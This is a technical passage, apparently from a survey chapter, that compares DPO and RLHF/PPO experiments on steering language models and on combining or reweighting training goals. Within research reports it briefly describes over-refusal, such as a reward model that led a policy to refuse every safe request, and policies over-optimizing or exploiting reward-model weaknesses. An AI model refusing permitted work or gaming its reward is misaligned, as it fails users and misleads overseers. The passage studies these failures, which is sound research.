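Researchers have also compared the two methods on real language models. They train one copy of a model toward a chosen behavior with DPO and another with RLHF, then measure how far each copy moved toward it and what else changed. The earliest tests favored DPO. Most later ones favored PPO or another kind of online training, although the gaps are often small and the two training setups usually differ in other ways besides the reward model.

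### The film-review test

In one experiment in the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue the opening words of IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. The model wrote pairs of continuations, and an existing sentiment classifier, which estimates how likely a text is to be positive, picked the better one in each pair. Because the same classifier replaced human raters and graded the trained models, the researchers knew the true reward exactly.

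The researchers compared several methods across 22 training runs, varying how close each one kept the policy to the reference model. They set $\beta$ between 0.05 and 5 for DPO, and a target KL divergence between 3 and 12 for PPO. Every 100 training steps, they recorded the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model, and plotted one against the other. A better method produces more positive reviews at the same KL divergence. DPO got a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence.

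This experiment is still the cleanest evidence on control, because most other tests need a judge. Nobody knows the true reward behind human preferences, so researchers ask more raters or another language model how well the output shows the desired behaviour, and a method can score well just by matching the judge's tastes. In this experiment, the researchers could compute the true reward of any text. They also plotted it against the KL divergence from the starting model, so a method couldn't win simply by moving the policy further away. The divergence is a crude measure of precision, though, since a shift toward cheerful adjectives and a shift toward bad grammar can add the same amount to it.

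Rafailov and colleagues also ran PPO with the classifier itself as the reward, and DPO still did better. No method can beat a run that has found the best policy, so these PPO runs evidently hadn't found it, even though the researchers tried both an off-the-shelf implementation and one with normalized rewards and further tuning. Shi and colleagues suspect that a weak reward model helped DPO on this task, but that can't explain the gap that remains when PPO has the true reward, so at least part of DPO's lead came from PPO failing to fully optimize its reward.

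The test doesn't show what happens with larger models or subtler goals. GPT-2-large is small and had already learned to write positive film reviews, so training only had to make them more frequent. The classifier also applied one standard throughout, unlike a group of human raters. Because the goal had no set endpoint, the test measured how efficiently each method made the reviews more positive, but not whether a developer could stop the model at mildly favorable.

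### Summaries and news articles

To test a goal set by people, Rafailov and colleagues used the Reddit summaries and human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had released. They trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with summaries written by people. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO's summaries won about 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untrained model, while DPO's fell much less.

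People who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. This is a modest lead, and two people judging the same pair agreed only 65 percent of the time. A third test, on dialogue, provided little comparison of the methods, because the publicly available PPO model that the researchers tried did no better than the base model with any prompt or temperature they used. They instead compared DPO with sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, and DPO did about as well.

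The researchers then tested both summarizing policies on news articles, although they had trained them only on Reddit posts. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 31 percent at 0.25, compared with 26 and 23 percent for PPO's. These rates are far below the Reddit results, although the reference summaries for news may have been harder to beat. DPO kept its lead even though PPO had also trained on additional unlabeled Reddit posts, which might have been expected to help it on new material. Rafailov and colleagues call this initial evidence that DPO generalizes about as well as PPO, and ask for a fuller study.

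### PPO after careful tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO did badly in academic tests because researchers ran it with poor settings. They trained a code-writing model with 34 billion parameters on APPS, a set of programming problems. Before any reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.6 percent of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with a batch size of 64 lowered this to 18 percent. Rescaling the learning signal within each batch brought the score back to 38.1 percent, much larger batches raised it to 42.3 percent, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4 percent.

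Updating the reference model during training also changes what the KL penalty measures. The penalty then depends on the policy's distance from the current reference model instead of the original one, so the policy can move further from its starting point than the penalty at any moment indicates.

PPO beat DPO on dialogue in an experiment by Xu and colleagues, who used each method to train Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 rated the PPO model's answer better in 42 percent of comparisons, the DPO model's better in 30 percent, and the rest as ties.

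Xu and colleagues' safety experiment tests control more directly because its goal had an explicit order of priority, with safety before helpfulness. They used the SafeRLHF dataset, in which experts had labelled each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and safety. The researchers marked the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Models released with the dataset did the scoring.

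| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after supervised training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO repeated on new answers, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
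| PPO, after supervised training on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

*Results of Xu and colleagues for Llama 2 7B. Zero on the helpfulness scale is the score of Beaver, the model released with the dataset.*

From the same starting point, PPO reached the safety goal, while DPO got barely halfway. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's shortfall to a mismatch between the answers in the preference pairs, which other models had written, and the answers their own model tended to give. Supervised training on safe answers from the dataset reduced this mismatch and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 percentage points.

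The choice of training pairs mattered as much. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, DPO still trains the model to favour one unsafe answer over the other, and leaving these pairs out improved both safety and helpfulness. Leaving out pairs of two safe answers again improved safety but lowered helpfulness by more than five points, as expected, because the labels on those pairs rewarded helpfulness.

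### A reward model, fresh samples and extra prompts

A typical PPO run differs from a typical DPO run in three independent ways: it uses a separate reward model to score answers, it trains the policy on answers the policy has just written, and it can include prompts for which nobody has labelled any answers. If PPO performs better, that doesn't by itself show that the reward model helped, because either of the other two differences could be responsible.

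Some experiments keep the DPO loss and change the data. Online DPO trains on newly written pairs of answers at every step, labelled by a rater or a reward model. A version that takes fewer resources works in rounds. The policy writes a large batch of answers, a reward model labels them, DPO trains on the result, and the improved policy writes the next batch. Because neither version uses PPO, any gain over ordinary DPO comes from the new answers and their labels.

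Xu and colleagues tested DPO repeated in rounds on new answers. In the dialogue test, they scored all policies with a reward model not used in training. DPO got 0.611, DPO on new answers 0.678, and PPO 0.718, so using new answers closed a little over 60 percent of the gap between DPO and PPO. In the safety test, repeating DPO on new answers matched PPO's safety rate by the second round, but it never matched PPO's helpfulness, which ended almost five points higher.

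They found a larger gap in code. For programming problems they didn't need a learned reward model, because they could run each program on test cases, which is close to a perfect label. PPO solved 9.1 percent of the competition-level APPS problems, against 3.9 percent for the model before reinforcement learning and 3.7 percent for DPO on newly sampled programs. The advantage can't come from a reward model that neither method had. It may still come from freshness, since the samples for DPO came from the base model and not from the policy as it improved. (PPO's advantage also depended on size. With a model of seven billion parameters, supervised training alone did slightly better than PPO.)

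In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed PPO from the comparison by training every policy with the same loss, IPO, on the same prompts. Offline policies learned from a fixed set of response pairs. Online policies learned from pairs they had just generated, labelled by a preference model trained on the same fixed set. A much larger model, with 11 billion parameters against the policy's 770 million, replaced the human raters. It labelled the original pairs and judged the final answers, so the researchers again knew the true preferences.

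Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four tasks (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat). It also generally did better at the same KL divergence. Its lead was large for summaries and helpfulness and small for the other two. Tang and colleagues pooled results from many settings for the offline policies but used only one setting for the online policies, so the comparison if anything favored offline training.

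They then asked why the online policies did better than the offline ones. They saved every pair that an online run had produced, together with the preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, and shuffling them slightly didn't make the result worse. When the pairs were in random order, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on most tasks, though on general chat it came close to the online result. Since the answers and labels were the same in every order, the preference model's labels and the variety of the answers can't account for most of the gain. The answers have to come from a policy close to the one that is learning from them.

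Offline training on high-quality answers, taken from a finished online policy and labelled by the 11-billion-parameter judge, also improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs written by a model close to the starting one worked better. Swamy and colleagues used the same approach to get their improvement in summarization.

The policy's new samples need labels at every training step, and people are too slow and expensive to provide them. A reward model trained on the raters' choices scores the samples instead. It can score answers the raters never saw, including ones the policy would not have written when they made their choices, but the scores reflect the raters' preferences only insofar as the model predicts those preferences correctly.

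In a third comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested each difference in turn. They trained Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with DPO and PPO on five preference datasets. PPO used a reward model and fresh samples, but only the prompts already in each dataset. Over 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness and almost the same on instruction following.

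The researchers next improved only the reward model. A reward model with 70 billion parameters was far better than one with 13 billion at picking the best of 16 answers. But when PPO trained on its scores, the policy's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of a gain in grade-school mathematics from 53 to 58 percent. Training the smaller reward model on more datasets raised its score on a standard test of reward models from 61 to almost 80, but the resulting policy was slightly worse. With the larger reward model, PPO also worked well with a weaker KL penalty, so a developer could let the policy move further from its starting point before the reward model's errors began to matter.

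Adding prompts to PPO training helped only when the goal was narrow. To improve grade-school mathematics, Ivison and colleagues trained a model with PPO on questions from the test's training set, using the larger reward model and no labelled pairs for those questions. Accuracy rose from 46 percent before preference training to 62 percent. With the smaller reward model, prompts unlike those in its training data made results worse. A broader mixture of mathematics and coding prompts lowered the overall average for Tülu 2 by 0.4 points. In a repeat with a model based on Llama 3, the same mixture cut the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. Unlike plain DPO, PPO lets a developer choose extra prompts for the policy to train on, but some choices can sharply lower scores.

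That repeat also confirmed the main comparison, with PPO at 64.9 and DPO at 64.1. (A sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, but the scores have PPO ahead.)

All of these differences are small compared with the effect of the preference pairs. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61, a spread of 9.5 points. Changing the algorithm moved the average by less than one point. The largest policy in these experiments had 34 billion parameters, so they give no direct evidence about today's most capable models. However, Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training persisted as they made the policy larger.

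### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

*Likelihood displacement* is DPO's tendency to make the preferred answer less likely along with the rejected one. Tang and colleagues measured the effect with the IPO loss. The average log probability of the preferred answers in the original pairs fell in every training run, most clearly in the offline ones. Some of the fall may be harmless, since the supervised round had just trained the model on these same answers and their probabilities started out high. Tang and colleagues note that others have seen milder declines on other datasets.

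A likely reason is that the same network produces both answers. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer also lowers the probability of similar answers, and the preferred answer is often very similar. Whether this matters depends on which answers gain the lost probability.

In an invented example, a model answers a dangerous request with a polite refusal 60 percent of the time, a curt refusal 30 percent of the time, and actual help 10 percent of the time. A rater sees the two refusals and prefers the polite one. Training on that preference might end with polite refusals at 80 percent, curt ones at 4 and help at 16, or with polite refusals at 20 percent, curt ones at 1 and help at 79. The DPO loss is the same in both cases because a polite refusal is twenty times as likely as a curt one in each. A rater who only chose between refusals can therefore help produce a model that usually complies.

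Xu and colleagues observed probability shifting to unintended outputs in two experiments. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that appeared in no preference pair from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such answers rare. Its reward model also scored some of them too highly, but the KL penalty limited how far the policy shifted toward them.

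The other case involved a full-sized model and a harder task, the competitive programming problems in CodeContests. The researchers used DPO to train the model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect program from the dataset. After one pass through the data, the model solved none of the test problems and wrote many meaningless fragments of code. It had solved 15.2 percent before this training, and PPO raised that to 22.4 percent. Every label in the DPO dataset was right, so the failure was not caused by errors in the preferences.

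### Pushing too far

Over-optimization, in which a model's score rises while its true quality falls, was first known as a problem with reward models. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in performance late in their dialogue runs and asked whether DPO had a similar problem.

Tang and colleagues found that as the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell in both online and offline training, on all four tasks. The problem persisted without a separate preference model because a finite set of preference pairs is also an imperfect stand-in for what raters want. In online training, part of the cause was that the preference model became less accurate as the policy's answers grew less like the ones it was trained on.

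Pushing a model harder in the chosen direction eventually moves it away from the goal. Tang and colleagues could see the turning point because they could measure the true preference. A developer who can't measure it must either guess where the turning point is or collect new human judgments to find it.

The point at which further training starts to hurt also differs between behaviours. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO training, the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the answers, kept improving. But scores for grade-school mathematics and for following precise formatting instructions fell, so a developer tracking only AlpacaEval would have missed the decline.

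Models are often over-optimized for length. If raters prefer longer answers, or if the longer answer in a pair happens to be better, both a reward model and DPO's implicit reward can come to favour length itself. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues undervalued good edits that shortened a summary, and DPO has no safeguard against the same mistake.

The bias can also affect the judge, which makes comparisons between methods harder to trust. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When they asked it only which summary was better, it preferred DPO's to PPO's 47 percent of the time. When they asked it to consider conciseness as well, it preferred DPO's 54 percent of the time, so changing one instruction reversed the winner. People preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time, and the researchers used the second instruction for their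 main results because it gave results closer to human opinion.

Some side effects come from the preferences themselves. Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on choices made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. Such data is meant to improve conversation, and the score for instruction following did rise, but the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The researchers suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. PPO transmitted less of that preference, which is better precision if the developer wanted only better conversation, but worse reach if the goal was to match the volunteers' choices exactly.

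As a side effect, PPO made policies much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, even without being shown examples of this. Ivison and colleagues think this behaviour may explain the gains in reasoning.

### Why implicit rewards judge new answers less well

A DPO-trained policy can serve as a reward model because its implicit reward ranks any two answers. Comparing it with a separate reward model trained on the same pairs directly tests how well each has learned the raters' preferences.

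Tang and colleagues ran this test with models of the same size. On the original pairs, the separate preference model agreed with the judge about 70 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the task, while the offline policies, trained with IPO, peaked at around 70 percent. They then tested both on answers that an online policy had written as it drifted away from the original pairs. The separate model became less accurate but generally remained much more accurate than the policies.

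They offer two possible reasons. A separate model outputs a single number, whereas a policy's judgment depends on the probabilities it assigns to two whole answers, which is probably harder to learn and less likely to carry over to new text. Their preference model also took both answers as input together, while the reward model in standard RLHF scores each answer alone. Swamy and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with a standard reward model, so seeing both answers together can't be the only reason. The gap would also follow from Shi and colleagues' argument that a policy's target includes the reference model's tendencies as well as the raters' preferences.

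However, Tang and colleagues found almost no relationship among the offline policies between how accurately a policy ranked the pairs and how good its answers were. Online policies produced the best answers but ranked the original pairs no better than chance. Training had shifted their outputs so far that they no longer resembled those pairs.

To check whether steering has worked, someone has to read what the model writes. Training software for DPO typically reports how often the implicit reward ranks the preferred response in a pair above the rejected one. This figure rises during training as the policy learns the preference labels, but it doesn't measure whether the model behaves as intended.

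### Setting the strength of a trait

A preference label records which of two answers is better but not by how much. A developer who wants a slightly warmer assistant and one who wants an effusive assistant could end up with identical preference pairs. With plain DPO, they could then get different models only by changing $\beta$ or the length of training.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add the missing information to the loss. Where DPO rewards any lead of the preferred answer's implicit reward over the rejected one's, their method subtracts an offset $\Delta$ from the lead:

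$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)-\Delta\big),\qquad \Delta=\alpha\,\log\big(\text{score}(y_w)-\text{score}(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and the scores come from a classifier or from raters who score each answer. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much the scores count, and when $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary DPO.

The effect is easiest to see at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero. Ordinary DPO then gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 1, a pair whose scores differ by $d$ gets a weight of $d/(1+d)$. In the film-review test of Amini and colleagues, scores ran from 0 to 2. A glowing review and a hostile one might differ by 1.9 and get a weight of 0.66, while two glowing reviews that differ by 0.1 get a weight of 0.09. The policy therefore learns mostly from pairs with large score differences.

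Policies trained with the offset produced all of the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and KL divergence with 5,000 pairs, 66 percent of them with 7,500, and all of them again with 10,000. In a second test, on toxic text, the offset almost halved toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ordinary DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up. The offset seems to help most when pairs are scarce, which makes sense if the grades supply information that would otherwise require more pairs.

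The result was weaker for summaries, where the offset came from human grades on a seven-point scale. The new method won between 48 and 62 percent of direct comparisons across five temperatures, on only 100 test posts. In the film-review test, raising $\alpha$ gave more positive text and a larger KL divergence, so $\alpha$ does control the strength of the steering. But $\alpha$ doesn't set a stopping point, and neither does DPO when the labels are unanimous.

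Making models express emotions such as joy, anger or guilt, or traits such as extraversion, is a harder test of steering strength, and DPO did badly on it. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, instructions in the prompt, and *vector injection*, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations while it writes. GPT-4o recognized the intended emotion in 58 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's open-ended answers after the best DPO run, 74 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and 87 percent when the prompt contained instructions and examples.

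The researchers tried to control the emotion's intensity by varying the number of training steps. More supervised training strengthened the emotion fairly smoothly, while more DPO training changed it unpredictably and made the writing worse. Vector injection gave the smoothest control, because the emotion grew steadily with the size of the added vector, but large vectors also damaged the text. Prompts were reliable but hard to adjust by degree, since "slightly" and "intensely" produced much the same amount of emotion.

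The study has no PPO or reward-model arm, so it can't show that RLHF would have done better. The preference pairs may also have put DPO at a disadvantage. The best DPO run used short texts by internet users, sorted by emotion, which are far from anything the model would write. Experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues suggest that this mismatch hurts DPO. The supervised run reported beside it used a different dataset. A fairer test would have the model write several answers at different intensities and ask raters which is closest to the intended level.

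Results also depend on how one measures the trait. For extraversion, both DPO and supervised fine-tuning did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but poorly when the model had to respond to a situation in its own words, or when a classifier assessed its style. The models had learned to describe themselves as extraverts but not to write like them. A developer who used only the questionnaire would have overestimated how far the training had changed the models' behaviour.

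Training may give only imprecise control over how strongly a model shows a behaviour, partly because it can leave the unwanted tendency in place. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) switched off individual parts of a model and measured how each one affected a chosen preference. On the same prompt, some parts pushed toward the preferred behaviour and others pushed against it. DPO rearranged these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but they sometimes persisted. The model's visible behaviour then depends on which effects are stronger.

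Zhang and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on that adjusts its internal activations at a few places. The add-on has between 256 and 16,384 trainable parameters, and they trained it on preference pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's. They report results competitive with those of publicly released DPO models on film reviews, Reddit summaries, and questions where the supplied evidence contradicts what the model has learned. The comparison is loose because the released models had different training data and computing budgets. The add-on's strength is adjustable, and a developer can turn it off while the model is in use.

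## Experiments on combining goals and changing them after training

Goals often change after people have supplied their preferences. A company may decide that its assistant should give shorter answers, or that it refuses too many harmless requests. How much work the change takes depends on what the developer kept from the first round of training. After plain DPO, the developer has the preference pairs and the trained policy. After RLHF, the developer also has a reward model. Without collecting new labels, the developer can inspect this model, reuse it on new prompts, or combine its scores with a written rule or the scores of other reward models.

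### How weights change the winner

Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a medical question for completeness, and another scores them for conciseness. The developer multiplies each score by a weight, then adds each answer's weighted scores.

| | Completeness | Conciseness | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
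| Short answer | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.85 |

The long answer scores higher than the short one only when completeness gets more than 40 percent of the weight. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy gives the long answer over 99.9 percent of the time with the first set of weights and about 8 percent of the time with the second. A developer who recorded only that raters preferred the long answer overall can't do this calculation, because the label doesn't include a score for each quality.

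The weights are hard to interpret because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' rewards reflects how strongly raters agree. If 90 percent of raters find answer A more polite and 60 percent find answer B more accurate, the gaps are 2.2 for politeness and 0.4 for accuracy. With equal weights, A wins. B wins only if accuracy has more than five times the weight of politeness. Equal weights therefore favor the quality raters agree about most, which may not be the one that matters most to the developer.

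### Separate reward models for separate errors

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) combined three reward models to train a model to answer questions from supplied passages. Raters marked the irrelevant or repetitive parts of each answer, the wrong or unsupported parts, and any missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each type of error, then used PPO to train T5-large, a small model by current standards, on the weighted sum of the three scores.

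The researchers then changed the goal without collecting new feedback. They kept the weights for accuracy and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3, and set the weight for relevance to 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2. Answers were about 32 percent longer at 0.3 than at 0.4, and about 46 percent longer at 0.2 than at 0.4. As the relevance weight fell, the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76 to 82 to 86 percent, while the share of sentence parts without relevance errors fell from 64 to 51 to 43 percent.

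The relevance weight also affected the length and accuracy of answers. The reward model for relevance penalized background information. When a policy leaves out this information, it copies less from the passages and makes more factual mistakes. Removing the relevance reward made answers about 75 percent longer, because the policy copied large parts of the passages. A developer who changes the weight on one goal may therefore change other behavior too.

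These scores came from the same imperfect reward models used to train the policies. The relevance model classified about 70 percent of sentence parts correctly. Wu and colleagues read 30 examples themselves and found the expected pattern in 24. Splitting up the feedback didn't seem to lower overall quality. When raters compared whole answers, they preferred the policy trained on three rewards in 30.5 percent of cases, preferred one trained on ordinary preference pairs in 24.5 percent, and rated the rest as ties. Marking errors took about as long as comparing answers, around six minutes per question.

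### Averaging finished policies

Wu and colleagues needed a separate PPO run for each set of weights. With three goals and weights in steps of 0.1, covering every combination would take 66 runs.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues needed only one training run per goal in *Rewarded soups* (2023). They trained copies of Llama 7B with PPO, each on a different reward, and averaged the copies' parameters. For a 70/30 mix, every parameter is 0.7 times its value in one copy plus 0.3 times its value in the other. This works because both copies start from the same pretrained model and training doesn't move them far apart, whereas averaging two neural networks would normally produce a useless one.

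For summaries, one reward favored completeness and the other factual accuracy. The researchers compared the averaged policies with policies trained on weighted sums of the two rewards, measuring how far each set of trade-offs fell short of an ideal point. Averaging did slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340, where lower is better) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). A user could choose a mix after training and get nearly the same result as training a policy for that mix. The same reward models graded the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would see the intended balance in the summaries.

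This kind of adjustment doesn't require a reward model. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used DPO to train one policy on pairs labelled for helpfulness and another on pairs labelled for harmlessness, then averaged the two policies. The averages gave worse trade-offs than the paper's proposed method, but they needed no further training or separate scores.

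### Adding written rules to a reward model

A developer may want a behavior that raters never judged but that is easy to describe. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. They turned a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticizes the user. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, another language model, the grader, estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that statement $i$ was true. The total reward was

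$$r_{\text{helpful}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

To set the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated good and bad answers whose correct ranking followed from the rules, then adjusted the weights so that, where possible, better answers scored at least one point higher than worse ones. For example, if the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer 2 points and a polite refusal 0, the refusal must earn at least 3 points more than the dangerous answer from the rules. Each type of response had only about 20 weights, so fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them only to improve the grader's instructions.

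For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on human ratings. Experienced annotators rated four answers to each of thousands of safety prompts, following detailed instructions based on the same policy. Members of the research team then judged the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
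|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and annotators' safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

*Results of Mu and colleagues for their largest policies.*

The combined score weights both columns equally. A developer who cares far more about safety would choose the model trained on the annotators' ratings, which produced no unsafe content in this test. But the rules did better at the researchers' goal of avoiding unsafe answers without refusing too much.

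An earlier version of the annotators' model had refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to the training pairs, where only a third of the safe prompts included a badly rated refusal, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing them was wrong. Safety data made up just 1 percent of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to cause the refusals. To fix the problem, the researchers had to add refusals to the data, train another reward model and run PPO again. With rules, the policy loses reward whenever it refuses a safe request.

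The rules also corrected reward models that were already biased. Adding them to the overcautious model trained on the annotators' ratings reduced unnecessary refusals by 16 percent. But the rules need a capable grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94 percent of the time and the smallest only 44 percent, which is worse than guessing. Rules are also much easier to write for refusals than for a good essay. Mu and colleagues suggest using them for clear requirements, such as avoiding slang, and leaving qualities like coherence to a reward model trained on human preferences.

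### Several goals with DPO

The simplest way to give DPO a second goal is to mix two sets of pairs and weight their losses. Zhou and colleagues tested this and got better trade-offs by combining one set of pairs with a separate reward model. In their method, multi-objective DPO, the policy's implicit reward should equal the weighted sum of the rewards for all the goals. With two goals, and weight $w$ on the one that the pairs record, the loss is

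$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big[\Delta\hat r-(1-w)\,\Delta r\Big]\right)$$

Here $\Delta\hat r$ is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, and $\Delta r$ is the same difference under the reward model for the other goal.

Suppose 73 percent of raters find answer A more helpful than answer B, which corresponds to a helpfulness gap of 1, and a safety reward model scores A 3 points lower than B. With a helpfulness weight $w$ of 0.9, the loss is lowest when A leads by $0.9-0.3=0.6$. With $w$ at 0.5, it is lowest when A trails by 1. If both answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, A's share of their combined probability ends at 65 percent with $w$ at 0.9 and 27 percent with $w$ at 0.5, so the same helpfulness labels can move the policy toward A or away from it.

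Zhou and colleagues compared their method, multi-objective DPO, with RLHF on weighted rewards. They used 10,000 examples about safety, with two existing reward models in place of human raters, and trained a separate policy for each of six weightings. Multi-objective DPO produced trade-offs at least as good as RLHF's. It generally did better on helpfulness, while RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a policy can easily become harmless by refusing to answer. Each policy took 4 hours of GPU time, compared with almost 14 for RLHF. No people judged the final answers, even in the tests that used real human preferences for training.

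This method avoids PPO and does not sample new answers, but it again requires a separate reward model for each goal other than the one recorded in the preference pairs. Changing the weights on the goals also requires training another policy.

*Hybrid Preference Optimization*, by Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu of Pinterest (2024), takes extra scores from outside the preference data. The researchers added a term to KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. The term gives more weight to answers with high scores for readability and safety. The readability scores came from a formula and the safety scores from an existing toxicity classifier, so neither required new preference labels.

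When readability was the only extra goal, the average reading level of answers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model fell from grade 9.4 with KTO to grade 7.6. About half as many answers were above ninth-grade level, and GPT-4 rated overall quality about the same. The gain was smaller when safety counted for 95 percent of the extra reward and readability for 5 percent. In that test, 24 percent of answers were above ninth-grade level, compared with 36 percent for KTO and 26 percent before preference training, so the extra reward mostly prevented KTO from making the answers harder to read. The differences in safety for this model were too small to distinguish from chance.

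Badrinath and colleagues also tried multi-objective DPO and report that the model ended up writing only in German. They used Zhou and colleagues' implementation, but with their own rewards and weights. One failed run doesn't outweigh the earlier results, but it suggests that the method can be sensitive to how developers set it up.

A developer can also change priorities without a scoring model, as long as raters' judgments of each quality are recorded separately. Xu and colleagues built their safety-first pairs from separate labels of this kind, and a different rule would produce new pairs from the same labels for another DPO run. By contrast, a single reward model trained on overall preferences has already combined the judgments.

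### One policy for many weightings

Recent work tries to avoid retraining by making the weight given to each goal part of the model's input. *One Model for All* (2026) distinguishes alignment to one fixed preference from *controllability*, where the model adapts its behavior to the preferences a user states. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a simple version in which each training prompt begins with a different mix of goals, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each goal. After training, a user can change the mix by editing that line.

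Other researchers leave the language model unchanged and adjust its output as it writes. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, train a small *value model* for each goal. *MAVIS* combines these models' predictions according to the weight the user gives each goal, and uses the result to shift the language model's probabilities toward the desired trade-off. They report better trade-offs than they got by averaging separately trained models.

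Feedback can also be text instead of numbers. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write answers that fit a piece of written feedback. They report that it produced less toxic text than PPO, and summaries as good as PPO's with 20 percent as many samples. Because the feedback directly specifies the kind of answer to produce, training needs no reinforcement learning.

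| Method | To change the weights | To add a goal | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on weighted rewards | New PPO run | New reward model and PPO run | Reward models |
| Averaged policies | New average, no training | One more training run | Reward models, or separate preference pairs with DPO |
| Rules and a reward model | Refit weights, new PPO run | New rules, refit weights, new PPO run | Reward model and a language model as grader |
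| Multi-objective DPO | New run on the same pairs | New reward model and run | Preference pairs and reward models |
| Hybrid preference optimization | New run on the same answers | New formula or classifier, new run | Preference labels and outside scores |
| Weights in the prompt | Edit the prompt | New training run | Usually a reward for each goal during training |
| Value models | Change the numbers | One more value model | Value models, while the language model writes |

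Stating weights in a prompt may not work as precisely as the percentages suggest. *MATO* (2026) compares methods that train for different weightings with methods that only describe the preferences in a prompt. The trained methods moved smoothly from one goal to the other as the weights changed, but their answers generally fit the preferences less well, and they were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models. Prompting alone produced answers that fit the preferences better but responded poorly to changes in the weights. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to set the intensity of an emotion through the prompt. *MATO* also proposes a method that handles each preference separately and combines the resulting probabilities as the model writes. The paper reports that this method fits the preferences better than prompting alone and responds better to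 changes in the weights.

### Telling a judge what to prefer

In a third design, the developer gives a language model, the *judge*, an instruction describing the desired behavior, and the judge then compares or scores the answers. To change the goal, the developer rewrites the instruction and trains the policy again on the new judgments.

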